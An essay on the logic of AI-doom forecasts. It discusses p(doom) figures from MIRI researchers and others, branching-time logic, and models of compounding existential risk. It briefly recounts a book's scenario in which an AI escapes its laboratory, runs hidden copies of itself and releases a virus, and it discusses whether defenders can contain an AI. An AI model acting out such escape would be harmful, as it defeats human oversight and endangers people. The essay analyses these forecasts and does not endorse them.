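# Whether forecasts of unavoidable AI catastrophe are consistent with many possible futures

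## The forecast, the many futures and the apparent contradiction

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are predictions that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct or permanently deprive humans of control over their future. People who make them often give a p(doom), the probability they assign to such an outcome, either by a stated date or ever. Several well-known researchers and executives have given figures between 10% and 25%. Members of a smaller group, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, give far higher figures. Sometimes they leave out the number and write that everyone will die.

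The same people also talk about the future as a set of alternatives. They write scenarios, argue about where each policy would lead, and campaign for one course over another. This seems hard to reconcile with a forecast of unavoidable catastrophe. If events could take an enormous number of courses from here, surely a few should turn out well, if only by luck.

Whether this is a real contradiction depends partly on what the pessimists claim, which is usually less than their titles suggest. It also depends on what "future" means, since people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

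### What the pessimists assert

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now president of MIRI, has given three figures that look inconsistent at first. The earliest is from July 2022, when *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2022), put the probability of "ruin" within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He counted only the danger that such a system pursues goals its makers never intended, not deliberate misuse. His figure stayed above 90% even after he considered ways humanity might avoid the problem altogether, such as learning to run copies of human brains on computers first. In a footnote, he corrected readers who thought he was arguing that the chance was small but the harm enormous.

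He still allowed that humanity might survive if it turned out to be much more competent about AI than he expected, or if his whole model was wrong. He also saw a "teeny chance" that humanity would get through the long list of things that he thought all had to go right.

Three years later, Soares gave a higher estimate, this time with a condition. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item based on an interview in The Times, reports that he put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. In October 2026, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports his answer that it looked to him like more than 50% "that we don't have a decade". In the same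 interview, he said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable."

His estimates of 90% in 2022, 95% in 2025 and 50% in 2026 measure different things. The first covers a lifetime, the second applies only if the world stays on its present course, and the third covers ten years. The sequence therefore doesn't necessarily show that he became slightly gloomier and then much more hopeful. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* similarly says that readers should compare other people's estimates only with the original wording and timeframe in mind.

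Someone can be nearly certain that AI development will lead to catastrophe if it continues as it is, yet put the overall probability of catastrophe only slightly above 50%. Suppose the probability is 95% if development continues and zero if governments stop it, and there is a 60% chance that they fail to stop it. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. The 60% is invented, but any figure below 100% would give an overall probability below 95%.

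According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares told Thompson that the solution "is to not build the thing that would kill everybody". He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems but allow narrower work to continue, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. His proposal makes sense only if some possible futures avoid the disaster and people can still steer towards them.

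In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes the forecast conditional on someone building superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at practically every kind of mental work. The forecast also depends on how it is built. According to Gioino's summary, the two argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly end human life if its makers used today's methods. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes the same condition. The claim therefore does not cover a superintelligence built much later, with a far better understanding of how to control it.

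Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes, so they don't mean "everyone dies" as a certainty. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would fault the shout for ignoring the possibility that a brilliant doctor might improvise a cure that leaves the friend paralysed but alive. Penguin, the publisher, says in its description of the book that humanity is on the path to extinction but that it is "not too late to change course".

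Yudkowsky on his own has sounded bleaker. Lawfare quotes a 2022 post in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". Lawfare's reviewer found his pessimism unchanged since. He once told a reporter that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5%, though he generally avoids percentages. Taken literally, "unattainable" is the closest he or Soares has come in writing to saying outright that every future ends in catastrophe. But it rests on a prediction that people will not try hard enough.

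His more recent conduct fits the softer reading better. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) announced in an anniversary post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they were giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book because "we need all hands on deck". An earlier essay on MIRI's site, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, is more explicit. It describes the situation as "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and its author adds that he would not be working on the problem at all if he were totally confident of a bad outcome.

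Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a higher probability than either of them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, which leaves 0.1% for other outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve alignment with enough time and care but is on course to fail. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, much as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, more time and better methods will not help, and the only protection is never to build one. Like theirs, his forecast depends on someone building a superintelligence, but it does not depend on the use of present methods.

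For comparison, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate (10% to 20%), and Elon Musk (up to 20%). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, gives more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Others besides MIRI also make conditional forecasts. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, most people "could die". Permanent loss of control counts as AI catastrophe in the broad sense, even if those deaths don't follow.

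Apart from one sentence of Yudkowsky's, none of the pessimists claims that catastrophe is both certain and unconditional. This weakens the apparent contradiction but doesn't remove it. The futures in which someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods still differ in who builds it, when, with what design and under which governments, yet the pessimists hold that nearly all of them end the same way. Soares compares his confidence to a prediction about playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster. He is sure that Carlsen would win but much less sure which piece would deliver the checkmate. A critic can accept every qualification above and still ask what justifies Soares's confidence.

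### Three things that people call futures

Forecasters write scenarios, or descriptions of how events might go, and readers often call these "futures". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains one in which an AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on machines that nobody is watching and eventually releases a virus. Penguin describes it as "one possible extinction scenario". Soares told Thompson that a real escaped AI would probably move faster, so he evidently does not expect the story to come true as written.

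Any scenario leaves out nearly every detail. The same scenario would fit whether the escape happened on a Tuesday or a Friday, from this data centre or that one. Each scenario therefore covers a vast number of possible courses of events, and counting scenarios does not show how probable an outcome is. If a forecaster writes five scenarios and four end badly, it does not follow that the chance of a bad ending is 80%, because she may have written more disasters simply because they interested her more.

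In the sense most relevant to the puzzle, a possible future is one course of events that could follow from the present, complete in every detail. There are immensely many possible futures, and exactly one will happen. People who object that surely *some* future goes well usually mean a future in this sense.

A third sense comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to work by the physicist Hugh Everett in the 1950s. On this interpretation, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches no longer interact. These are called Everett branches, and each has a weight, which is its share of the quantum probability. Every branch comes about on this interpretation, whereas only one of the possible futures does. Physicists disagree about whether the interpretation is true, and whether anyone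 survives in some branch is a separate question.

The three senses make it easy for people to misunderstand one another. The sentence "there are futures in which we survive" may mean that somebody has written a hopeful story, which is true but proves very little. It may mean that nothing about the world today rules out survival, which a complete pessimist would dispute. Or it may mean that survivors really will exist, in a branch that the rest of us can never reach.

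### Credence and chance

"Probability" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean chance, which is how likely the world itself makes an outcome, whatever anyone believes, or credence, which is how strongly someone believes something, as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and the toss is truly random. While the coin is in the air, the chance of heads is one half, and your credence should be too. Once it lands and your friend covers it with a hand, the chance of heads is either 1 or 0, because the coin already lies one way up. But you can't see it, so your credence in heads should still be one half.

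Figures for p(doom) are credences, or degrees of belief, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. According to IBTimes Australia, Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" when he gave the BBC his figure of 10% for extinction within a decade. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

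Two people can therefore share a p(doom) of 95% and hold quite different views of the world. One thinks events could still go either way, with a real 5% chance that they go well. The other thinks that facts about how AI works, which nobody yet knows, already determine the outcome, and her 5% reflects her uncertainty about those facts. The chance of a good outcome that Soares allowed in 2022 included both kinds of uncertainty. The "teeny chance" of getting everything right is a way for events to go well even if he understands the situation correctly. The possibility that his whole model is wrong is a doubt about his own theory.

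### The puzzle as three claims

With these terms in hand, the apparent contradiction comes down to three claims:

1. Every possible future ends in AI catastrophe.
2. There are many different possible futures.
3. The futures are independent of one another, and each has some real chance of escape.

For the conditional forecasts that Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy make, "possible future" means "possible future in which someone builds superintelligence" throughout. For Yudkowsky and Soares, it must also be built with present methods. None of the three claims certainty, so claim 1 is also stronger than what they say. Claim 1 is still the version to examine, because if it is consistent with there being many futures, the weaker forecasts are too.

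Claim 2, which hardly anyone disputes, is only about how many futures there are and how much they differ, not how they end. People who find the forecast obviously absurd tend to treat claim 2 as a refutation of claim 1, but their objection depends on claim 3, a much stronger claim that they usually assume without stating it when they say "many".

People who find Claim 3 natural are thinking of unfinished paths, such as "an American company gets there first" or "the breakthrough comes after 2035", each of which could still end in more than one way. A complete course of events includes its ending, so it has no remaining chance of escape. "Independent" means that learning how one of these paths would end should not change anyone's probability for the rest. "Real" means chance of the kind involved in the coin in the air, and a forecaster's doubts about her own theory do not count as chance of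 that kind.

The objection resembles the reasoning that someone with enough lottery tickets is almost certain to win, even though each ticket has only a tiny chance. This reasoning works for a million separate tickets but not for a million photocopies of one ticket, which all win or lose together.

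## What it means for every possible future to end in catastrophe

Claims 1 and 2 can be stated precisely enough to check whether they conflict. The method goes back to a letter that Saul Kripke, then 17 and later a famous logician, sent to the philosopher Arthur Prior in September 1958. Prior had been treating time as a line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, Kripke suggested a tree instead, in which the present moment has several possible next moments, each of these has several of its own, and so on. Prior worked out the details during the 1960s, and philosophers now call this branching time.

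### A tree that splits only towards the future

The tree consists of moments, each of which is the state of the whole world at an instant. A history is a path through the tree that runs without gaps as far back and as far forward as the tree goes. A possible future is the part of a history that comes after the present moment.

Two possible histories can share a past, but once they separate they never rejoin. Every moment therefore has one past, though it may have many futures. The philosophers Belnap, Perloff and Xu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), agree that a general state of affairs can come about in incompatible ways. But a moment is a particular event with its own past. If humanity dies out in 2030 on one path and in 2080 on another, "humanity is extinct" describes both endings, yet they are different moments on separate branches. So every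 path can end in catastrophe without the paths meeting at a single moment.

The tree represents what could really happen from a given moment, regardless of what anyone knows, so it concerns chance rather than credence. If the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one continuation, the tree has a single history and everything that happens is trivially inevitable. Claim 2 would then be true only of futures that are possible as far as anyone knows. The question is interesting only if the tree has several histories.

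### "On every path" and "on some path"

Let C stand for "AI catastrophe has happened". Catastrophe in the sense used here is permanent, so once C becomes true on a history it stays true. Three statements about C are important:

- **AF C** ("on every path, eventually"): every history through the present moment reaches C, now or later.
- **EF C** ("on some path, eventually"): at least one history through the present moment reaches C.
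- **EG ¬C** ("on some path, always not"): on at least one history through the present moment, C is false now and at every later moment.

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced this notation in 1981 as part of computation tree logic, a tool for reasoning about computer programs. An engineer might want to prove that a program answers every request on every possible run, or that no run crashes. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, describes software that checks such formulas automatically against a simplified model of a system.

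"Catastrophe is inevitable" means that a catastrophe eventually happens in every possible future (AF C). This claim is false exactly when there is at least one possible future in which catastrophe never happens (EG ¬C). The weaker claim that catastrophe is possible means only that it eventually happens in at least one future (EF C).

A counterexample to AF C must be a path on which AI catastrophe never happens. People sometimes answer a forecast of inevitable doom by pointing out that humanity could easily be flourishing in 2050, but this doesn't refute AF C, because the same path might reach catastrophe in 2051. The counterexample need not be a happy future. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2050, before anybody has built a dangerous AI, C never becomes true on that path and AF C is false.

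### Three paths to one outcome

Describing one situation in which two statements are both true proves that they are consistent. Suppose the tree contains only three histories from now on, and every catastrophe in it is an extinction.

Suppose that in 2027 the major governments either sign a treaty against building superintelligence or fail to agree. If they sign, work stops until 2041, when one government restarts it in secret and the treaty collapses. An AI kills everyone in 2045. If they fail to agree and chips and electricity stay cheap enough for progress to continue, companies race one another and catastrophe comes in 2030. If chips and electricity instead become too expensive in 2028, progress stalls until cheaper machines arrive in the 2070s. Somebody then trains a superintelligence with methods much like today's, and everyone dies in 2080.

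These futures differ in their politics and economics, and their extinction dates are up to fifty years apart, so claim 2 is true of this tree. Claim 1, AF C, is also true because every one of these futures reaches C. The two claims are therefore consistent.

A tree with a million paths would work equally well, as long as each one reached C somewhere. The example proves only that many possible futures are consistent with unavoidable catastrophe. It gives no reason to think the real tree looks like this one.

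Catastrophe is inevitable in this tree because all three paths end in it, but no single cause or date appears on all of them. Extinction by 2030, for example, happens on only one. Soares's chess comparison has the same structure.

On a fourth path, the treaty does not collapse in 2041. Governments keep renewing it forever, and nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Adding this path makes AF C false and EG ¬C true, because one exception is enough, however unlikely it is. If the fourth path had a one-in-a-billion chance, claim 1 would be false, but someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 99.9% would not need to revise that estimate.

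Only claim 3 conflicts with claim 1. Under claim 3, every unfinished path has a real chance of escape, which requires at least one history continuing from it to escape. AF C rules out any such history. The contradiction would remain even without the word "independent".

### "If anyone builds it" as a formula

Yudkowsky and Soares's title does not have the form AF C, because it begins with "if". Lawfare quotes the full sentence from the book. Its condition covers any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Let B stand for "someone has built such a superintelligence". The thesis is then

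AG (B → AF C),

which means that at every moment on every path, if B is true, then all paths from there lead to C. Put more simply, every history that contains B also contains C. This is conditional inevitability.

The thesis is true in the tree with four paths, because the three bad histories contain both B and C, and the history with the lasting treaty contains neither. It is therefore compatible with a future in which humanity survives because nobody builds the AI.

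| Statement, judged from the present | Three paths | Four paths |
|---|---|---|
| EF C: catastrophe is possible | true | true |
| AF C: catastrophe is inevitable | true | false |
| EG ¬C: some path avoids it forever | false | true |
| AF B: someone builds it on every path | true | false |
| AG (B → AF C): if anyone builds it, catastrophe is inevitable | true | true |

A pessimist who accepts the conditional thesis also needs AF B, the premise that somebody eventually builds the AI in question on every path, to reach AF C, the conclusion that every possible future ends in catastrophe. Someone who thinks a treaty could last forever rejects AF B but can still accept the title's claim, whereas someone who thinks a company might get lucky with present methods rejects the title's claim itself.

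However, people differ over which paths belong in the tree. Ju (2024), in *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time*, illustrates this with a prisoner, Adam, whose captors shut him in a cave with a leashed lion that they will release at midnight. He can take refuge in either of two small rooms, but the left one has a tiger in it. Neither his death nor his survival is necessary beforehand, but the captors' chief can correctly say that if Adam is in the left room tomorrow he will necessarily be dead, and that if he is in the right one he will necessarily be alive.

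But the chief also says that Adam will necessarily be in one of the rooms. Adam could physically sit down beside the lion, but the chief leaves out that timeline because he treats "people want to survive" as an unbreakable rule. In Ju's logic, a speaker starts with a set of such rules and discards every timeline that breaks one. To test "if X, then necessarily Y", the speaker temporarily adds X to the rules and checks whether Y holds in every remaining timeline. Ju notes that different people may accept different rules.

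The same applies to the treaty. Anyone who treats "governments never cooperate for long" as an unbreakable rule will exclude the fourth path, and catastrophe will then look unconditionally inevitable. Yudkowsky seems to have treated people's lack of effort as such a rule when he called survival "unattainable" in 2022. That may be a good prediction of how people will behave, but treating it as a law of nature makes an unlikely future look impossible.

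Even the conditional formula, AG (B → AF C), is stronger than what many pessimists mean. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's position as the claim that losing control is the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, and a default can have exceptions. Ju separates "must" from the weaker "ought to", using a version of Rasputin's murder as one example. The assassins feed him poisoned pastries, come back half an hour later and say, "He ought to be dead by now." Rasputin then opens his eyes and glares at them. Their statement was reasonable even though he was alive. The formula expresses a "must" and allows no exceptions, so it captures the book's title better than its considered position.

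### The point of no return

In the tree with four paths, catastrophe is not inevitable now, but it becomes inevitable later on three of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on future contingents notes more generally that something can be open at one moment and settled, or unpreventable, at another. The point of no return on a path is the first moment at which AF C is true. Prior described events that have reached this stage as "beyond stopping".

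Without a treaty in 2027, both remaining paths end in extinction, so the failure to agree is the point of no return for each. On the path with the race, extinction follows three years later. On the path where progress stalls, people live for another 53 years, and for most of that time they might reasonably believe that the danger has passed. On the path where the treaty collapses, the point of no return comes in 2041, four years before the end, while the path where humanity survives has no such point.

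Once AF C becomes true, it stays true. Branches never rejoin, so every history through a later moment also runs through the earlier one, and all of those histories contain C. So if people appear to pass the point of no return and then recover, they had not passed it.

If the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is right, the point of no return comes no later than when someone builds a superintelligence. It could come much earlier, for instance when the last political opportunity to prevent this disappears. If time is continuous, there may be a last moment at which escape is possible but no first moment at which it is impossible. If time moves in steps of, say, a day, there is a first step at which escape is impossible.

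### What no one can guarantee

A company could say truthfully that nothing it does by itself can prevent catastrophe. It would not follow that catastrophe is inevitable. Alur and colleagues developed alternating-time temporal logic to express differences of this kind. They treat the course of events as a game. At each step every player chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next moment. A strategy specifies what a player will do after any sequence of events. The formula

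⟨⟨group⟩⟩ G ¬C

is true if the members of the group have strategies that keep C false forever, whatever the other players do.

If the group includes every player in the game, nobody is left to interfere, and the formula means the same as EG ¬C. Inevitability, AF C, is therefore a very strong condition, because it is true only if the players could not avoid catastrophe even by all acting together.

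Suppose there are two AI companies, and catastrophe follows unless both stop. Neither company can prevent catastrophe alone, since the other may carry on. Together they can prevent it, and in at least one possible future they do, so it is not inevitable.

Nature can also be a player. Suppose the companies have gone too far to stop, and survival now depends on whether an untested method of controlling the AI happens to work. No group of people, not even all of humanity, can guarantee survival, but there is still a path on which the method works. So a proof that nobody can guarantee avoiding catastrophe would not prove AF C, though it would be alarming.

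Being able to prevent something also differs from being able to bring it about. Alur and colleagues give the example of a railway crossing with a train and a gate controller. The controller alone can keep the train out forever by refusing permission, but it cannot make the train enter, because entry takes both of them. The reverse is true of the two AI companies, since either can cause the disaster alone but preventing it takes both.

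One side's inability to guarantee a result also does not mean that its opponent can guarantee the opposite. Alur and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pick one of two moves at the same time. Player 1 cannot guarantee that the choices match, but player 2 cannot guarantee that they differ either. Player 1 is like a guard who can watch only one of two doors while an intruder picks a door at the same moment. So "the defenders cannot guarantee that they will contain the AI" does not imply "the AI can guarantee that it will escape". The inference is valid in games where the players take turns, because either one side can force the result it wants or the other side can prevent it.

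### Every path ends, but by when?

AF C doesn't specify a date, so it can be true even if one path reaches catastrophe in 2030 and another in the year 900,000. A forecaster might therefore believe that every future ends in catastrophe but deny that there is any date by which all of them will have ended.

If time moves in steps, each moment has finitely many possible next moments, and every path eventually reaches catastrophe, then every path reaches it by a single deadline. This follows from a result about infinite trees that Dénes Kőnig published in 1927, now known as Kőnig's lemma. According to the lemma, if a tree has infinitely many points but each point has only finitely many next steps, then the tree contains an infinitely long path.

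The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no single deadline covers every path, and cut each path off where it first reaches C. Then for any number of steps, some path goes at least that long without reaching C, so the part of the tree before catastrophe contains infinitely many moments. The present has only finitely many next moments, so at least one of them must have infinitely many pre-catastrophe moments after it. That moment also has finitely many next moments, so the same argument applies to it, and to each moment chosen this way. Repeating the choice forever traces a path that never reaches C. But every path reaches C, so some deadline must cover them all.

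In the tree with three paths, the deadline is 2080. In the real world it might be millions of years away, and the lemma gives no way to find it. Still, anyone who accepts the assumption and asserts AF C must accept that by some year every path will have ended in catastrophe.

Equivalently, if humanity could hold out for any given number of years, then it could hold out forever. Suppose governments must renew a treaty every year, and each year they might or might not do so. For every number of years, there is a possible future in which they have renewed it that many times, so there must also be one in which they always renew it, though its probability may be zero.

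The argument for a single deadline needs the assumption that each moment has finitely many possible next moments. If a moment had infinitely many, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the path through number *n* reached catastrophe after *n* years, then every path would end, but for any deadline, some path would outlast it. Physicists usually describe quantities such as position as continuous, which would allow infinitely many next moments, so the assumption is an idealisation.

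### Two meanings of "will"

Someone who says "AI will kill everyone" does not mention paths or possibilities. Prior distinguished two ways to understand such a sentence, which he named after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the medieval theologian William of Ockham.

On the Peircean reading, "AI will kill everyone" is true now only if AI kills everyone in every possible future. This is the same as AF C when every catastrophe is an extinction, as in the example. On the Ockhamist reading, the sentence is true if AI kills everyone in the actual future, whatever happens in the other possible futures. Prior's own Ockhamist system, however, makes a sentence true or false only relative to a chosen history. Philosophers who want the sentence to be simply true or false add that one history is the actual one, which some call the "thin red line".

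The four paths in the earlier tree could have these invented chances: 50% for the race, 20% for the long stall, 25% for the treaty that fails and 5% for the treaty that lasts. On the Peircean reading, "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will never kill everyone" are both false, because AI kills everyone on three of the paths but not on the other. On the Ockhamist reading, exactly one of them is true, though nobody yet knows which.

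Suppose the treaty fails and everyone dies in 2045. On the Ockhamist reading, a pessimist who said in 2026 that AI would kill everyone was right, even though survival was still possible until 2041. On the Peircean reading, her prediction was false when she made it and became true only in 2041, when survival became impossible.

The reply "some possible future goes well" therefore refutes only a Peircean prediction. An Ockhamist can agree that some possible futures are good and still maintain that none of them will happen. Ordinary predictions seem closer to the Ockhamist reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on future contingents points out that someone who says it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than "possibly" and less than "necessarily", and that the Peircean system cannot express anything in between. The truth of an Ockhamist prediction also doesn't make the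 event unpreventable, although arguments for fatalism often infer that it does.

Prior nevertheless preferred the Peircean reading, because he believed in free choice and thought nothing could make a statement about a free choice true before the person chose. In *The Open Future*, Todd (2021) rejects Prior's Peircean system but agrees that predictions of undetermined events are all false. In his view, as long as several futures remain possible, none of them is "the actual future".

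This position creates a problem for assigning probabilities to future events, which philosophers call the zero credence problem. *Postsemantic Peirceanism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2023) explains it with the example of someone about to toss a coin she knows to be fair. David Lewis's Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule, requires her credence, or degree of confidence, that the coin will land tails to match the known chance, which is 0.5. But on the Peircean reading, "it will land tails" is false, because the coin might land heads. If she should have no confidence in a sentence she considers false, her credence should be 0.

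In the tree with four paths, the chance of extinction is 95%, but a Peircean who knew this would have to set p(doom), understood as credence in "AI will kill everyone", at 0. Todd accepts the corresponding result for rain, that the right credence in "it will rain tomorrow" is 0 if it is objectively possible that tomorrow stays dry.

Iacona and Iaquinto try to keep the idea that such predictions are false without giving up sensible credences. As in the Ockhamist system, they evaluate "will" on one history at a time, and they consider all the histories only when defining truth for a whole sentence. A sentence is true now if it holds on every history through the present, and false otherwise. "The coin will land tails" is still false, but on this account it holds on some histories. They define the credibility of a sentence as the total chance of the histories on which it holds, which for tails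 is 0.5, as it should be.

In the tree with four paths, the credibility of "AI will kill everyone" is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.25, or 95%. For "AI will kill everyone by 2050" it is 75%, because the path with the long stall no longer counts. Both sentences are false on this account. That sounds odd, but a forecaster can still use the numbers in the normal way.

The repair makes "Either AI will kill everyone or it won't" true, as most people would want, but has the drawback that both halves are still false. Iacona and Iaquinto acknowledge this, and say they doubt that predictions of open events really are all false. They aim to give people who find that idea attractive a better version of it.

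Without the repair, the Peircean reading requires different credences in "AI will kill everyone" from some people who share a p(doom) of 95%. Those who think events could still go either way must give it a credence of 0, while those who think the outcome is already settled can give it 95%. With the repair, or on the Ockhamist reading, all of them can give it 95%. To find out which of them think catastrophe is inevitable, one has to ask them separately whether any possible future remains in which it never happens.

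## Why independence matters, over time and across futures

If governments have the same independent chance, below one, of renewing a treaty each year, the probability that they renew it forever is zero, even though a path on which they always renew it exists. "Every path ends in catastrophe" is therefore a stronger claim than "catastrophe has probability one". Critics of the pessimists multiply chances in the same way, but across many futures instead of many years, to argue that at least one future must turn out well. In both cases, whether multiplying is valid depends on what the years or futures have in common.

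### One future, year after year

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in every year that humanity reaches. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is 99% over one year and 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, over two. It falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 years and to about 0.7% over 500. It eventually drops below any positive number, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe forever is zero.

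A path without catastrophe still exists, because any given year could go well and nothing in the example prevents every year from going well. AF C, the claim that every path reaches catastrophe, is therefore false even though catastrophe has probability one. Mathematicians call such an outcome almost certain. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost certainly get tails at some point, but an endless run of heads is as possible as any other particular sequence.

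In a tree with finitely many paths, each with a positive chance, the two claims are equivalent, because a single good path would keep the probability of catastrophe below one. They can differ only when there are infinitely many paths.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and human survival, calls a catastrophe "inevitable" when the probability of surviving forever is zero. By the definition used here, such a catastrophe is only almost certain. The difference matters to the people living under the risk. If the risk is a constant 1% a year and humanity survives the next 400 years, its chance of surviving the century after that will still be 37%, the same as today, so there is no point before the catastrophe at which it becomes unavoidable.

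A p(doom) without a date is hard to interpret. A yearly risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 0.001% both make catastrophe certain eventually, provided the risk never changes and nothing else ends humanity first. But the average wait is 100 years at the higher risk and 100,000 years at the lower one. Someone who believes the lower figure could truthfully give a p(doom) of 100% and still think the chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years is about one in a thousand.

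### Risks that shrink fast enough

Now suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on. The later factors are so close to 1 that the product never falls below about 0.81, so humanity has about an 81% chance of never suffering the catastrophe, even though it faces some risk every year forever.

The risk has to fall fast enough, though. Suppose it is 1/10 in the first year, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on. The probability of survival is then 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 …, in which each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the probability of surviving *n* years is 9/(*n* + 9). This is 9% after 91 years and 1% after 891 years, and it keeps falling towards zero even though the yearly risk is only about 0.1% by year 891.

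As long as no single year's risk is 100%, humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 20%, while the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + … grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a continuous-time version, in which the cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate (the risk per unit of time). The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). This is 82% if X is 0.2, close to the 81% from the yearly calculation, and zero if X is infinite.

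An optimist who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, with no end date, makes a strong claim about the distant future. Unless something else ends humanity first, she must believe that the cumulative hazard from AI over all future time is only about 0.105.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this compounding to argue against two views that are often held together. Many people who work on existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) think that it is very high this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable because the future could be so long. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

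He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. A pessimist who expects today's danger to continue should therefore expect a short future, which makes saving it less valuable.

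Suppose people halve the risk for the present century only. If *r* is 20%, this adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth five centuries on average, including the present one. The gain is half a century. If *r* is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Cutting the present century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Thorstad also considers reductions by a fixed number of percentage points, which are worth less to a pessimist than to an optimist. Taking one point off a risk of 20% is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a risk of 2%.

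A pessimist can answer the argument by saying that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls such a period a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before learning to limit it. If the risk is 20% per century during a two-century period and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth about three centuries if the period lasts twenty, and about a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. The value falls because the chance of surviving the period drops from 64% for two centuries to about 1 in 70,000 for fifty.

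Thorstad doubts that pessimists have good reason to expect such a short period and such a large drop. They blame new technology for the present danger, and future technology will presumably be more powerful. The hope that humanity will grow wiser strikes him as too vague. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids, but he finds it hard to believe that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would defeat a superintelligence in control of Earth.

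Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for expecting the risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rate rises at first, then falls quickly enough for the cumulative risk to be finite. Thorstad objected to an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner because it treated consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger, and because it assumed that societies spend optimally on safety. In the newer model, risk rises with technology, but a planner still chooses well, though the planner may care little about the distant future. I therefore expect that Thorstad's second objection still largely applies.

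They also argue that halting technological progress is dangerous. If technology stops at a level with any risk, the hazard rate stays constant and the probability of lasting survival is zero, as in the example with 1% a year. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

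This doesn't show that halting work on superintelligence would be a mistake. Their 2024 paper distinguishes the risk of living with a technology from the risk of taking a particular step, such as an experiment that may go wrong. Moving faster reduces the first risk by shortening the time spent in a dangerous state, but it may not reduce the second, which we can avoid altogether by never taking the step.

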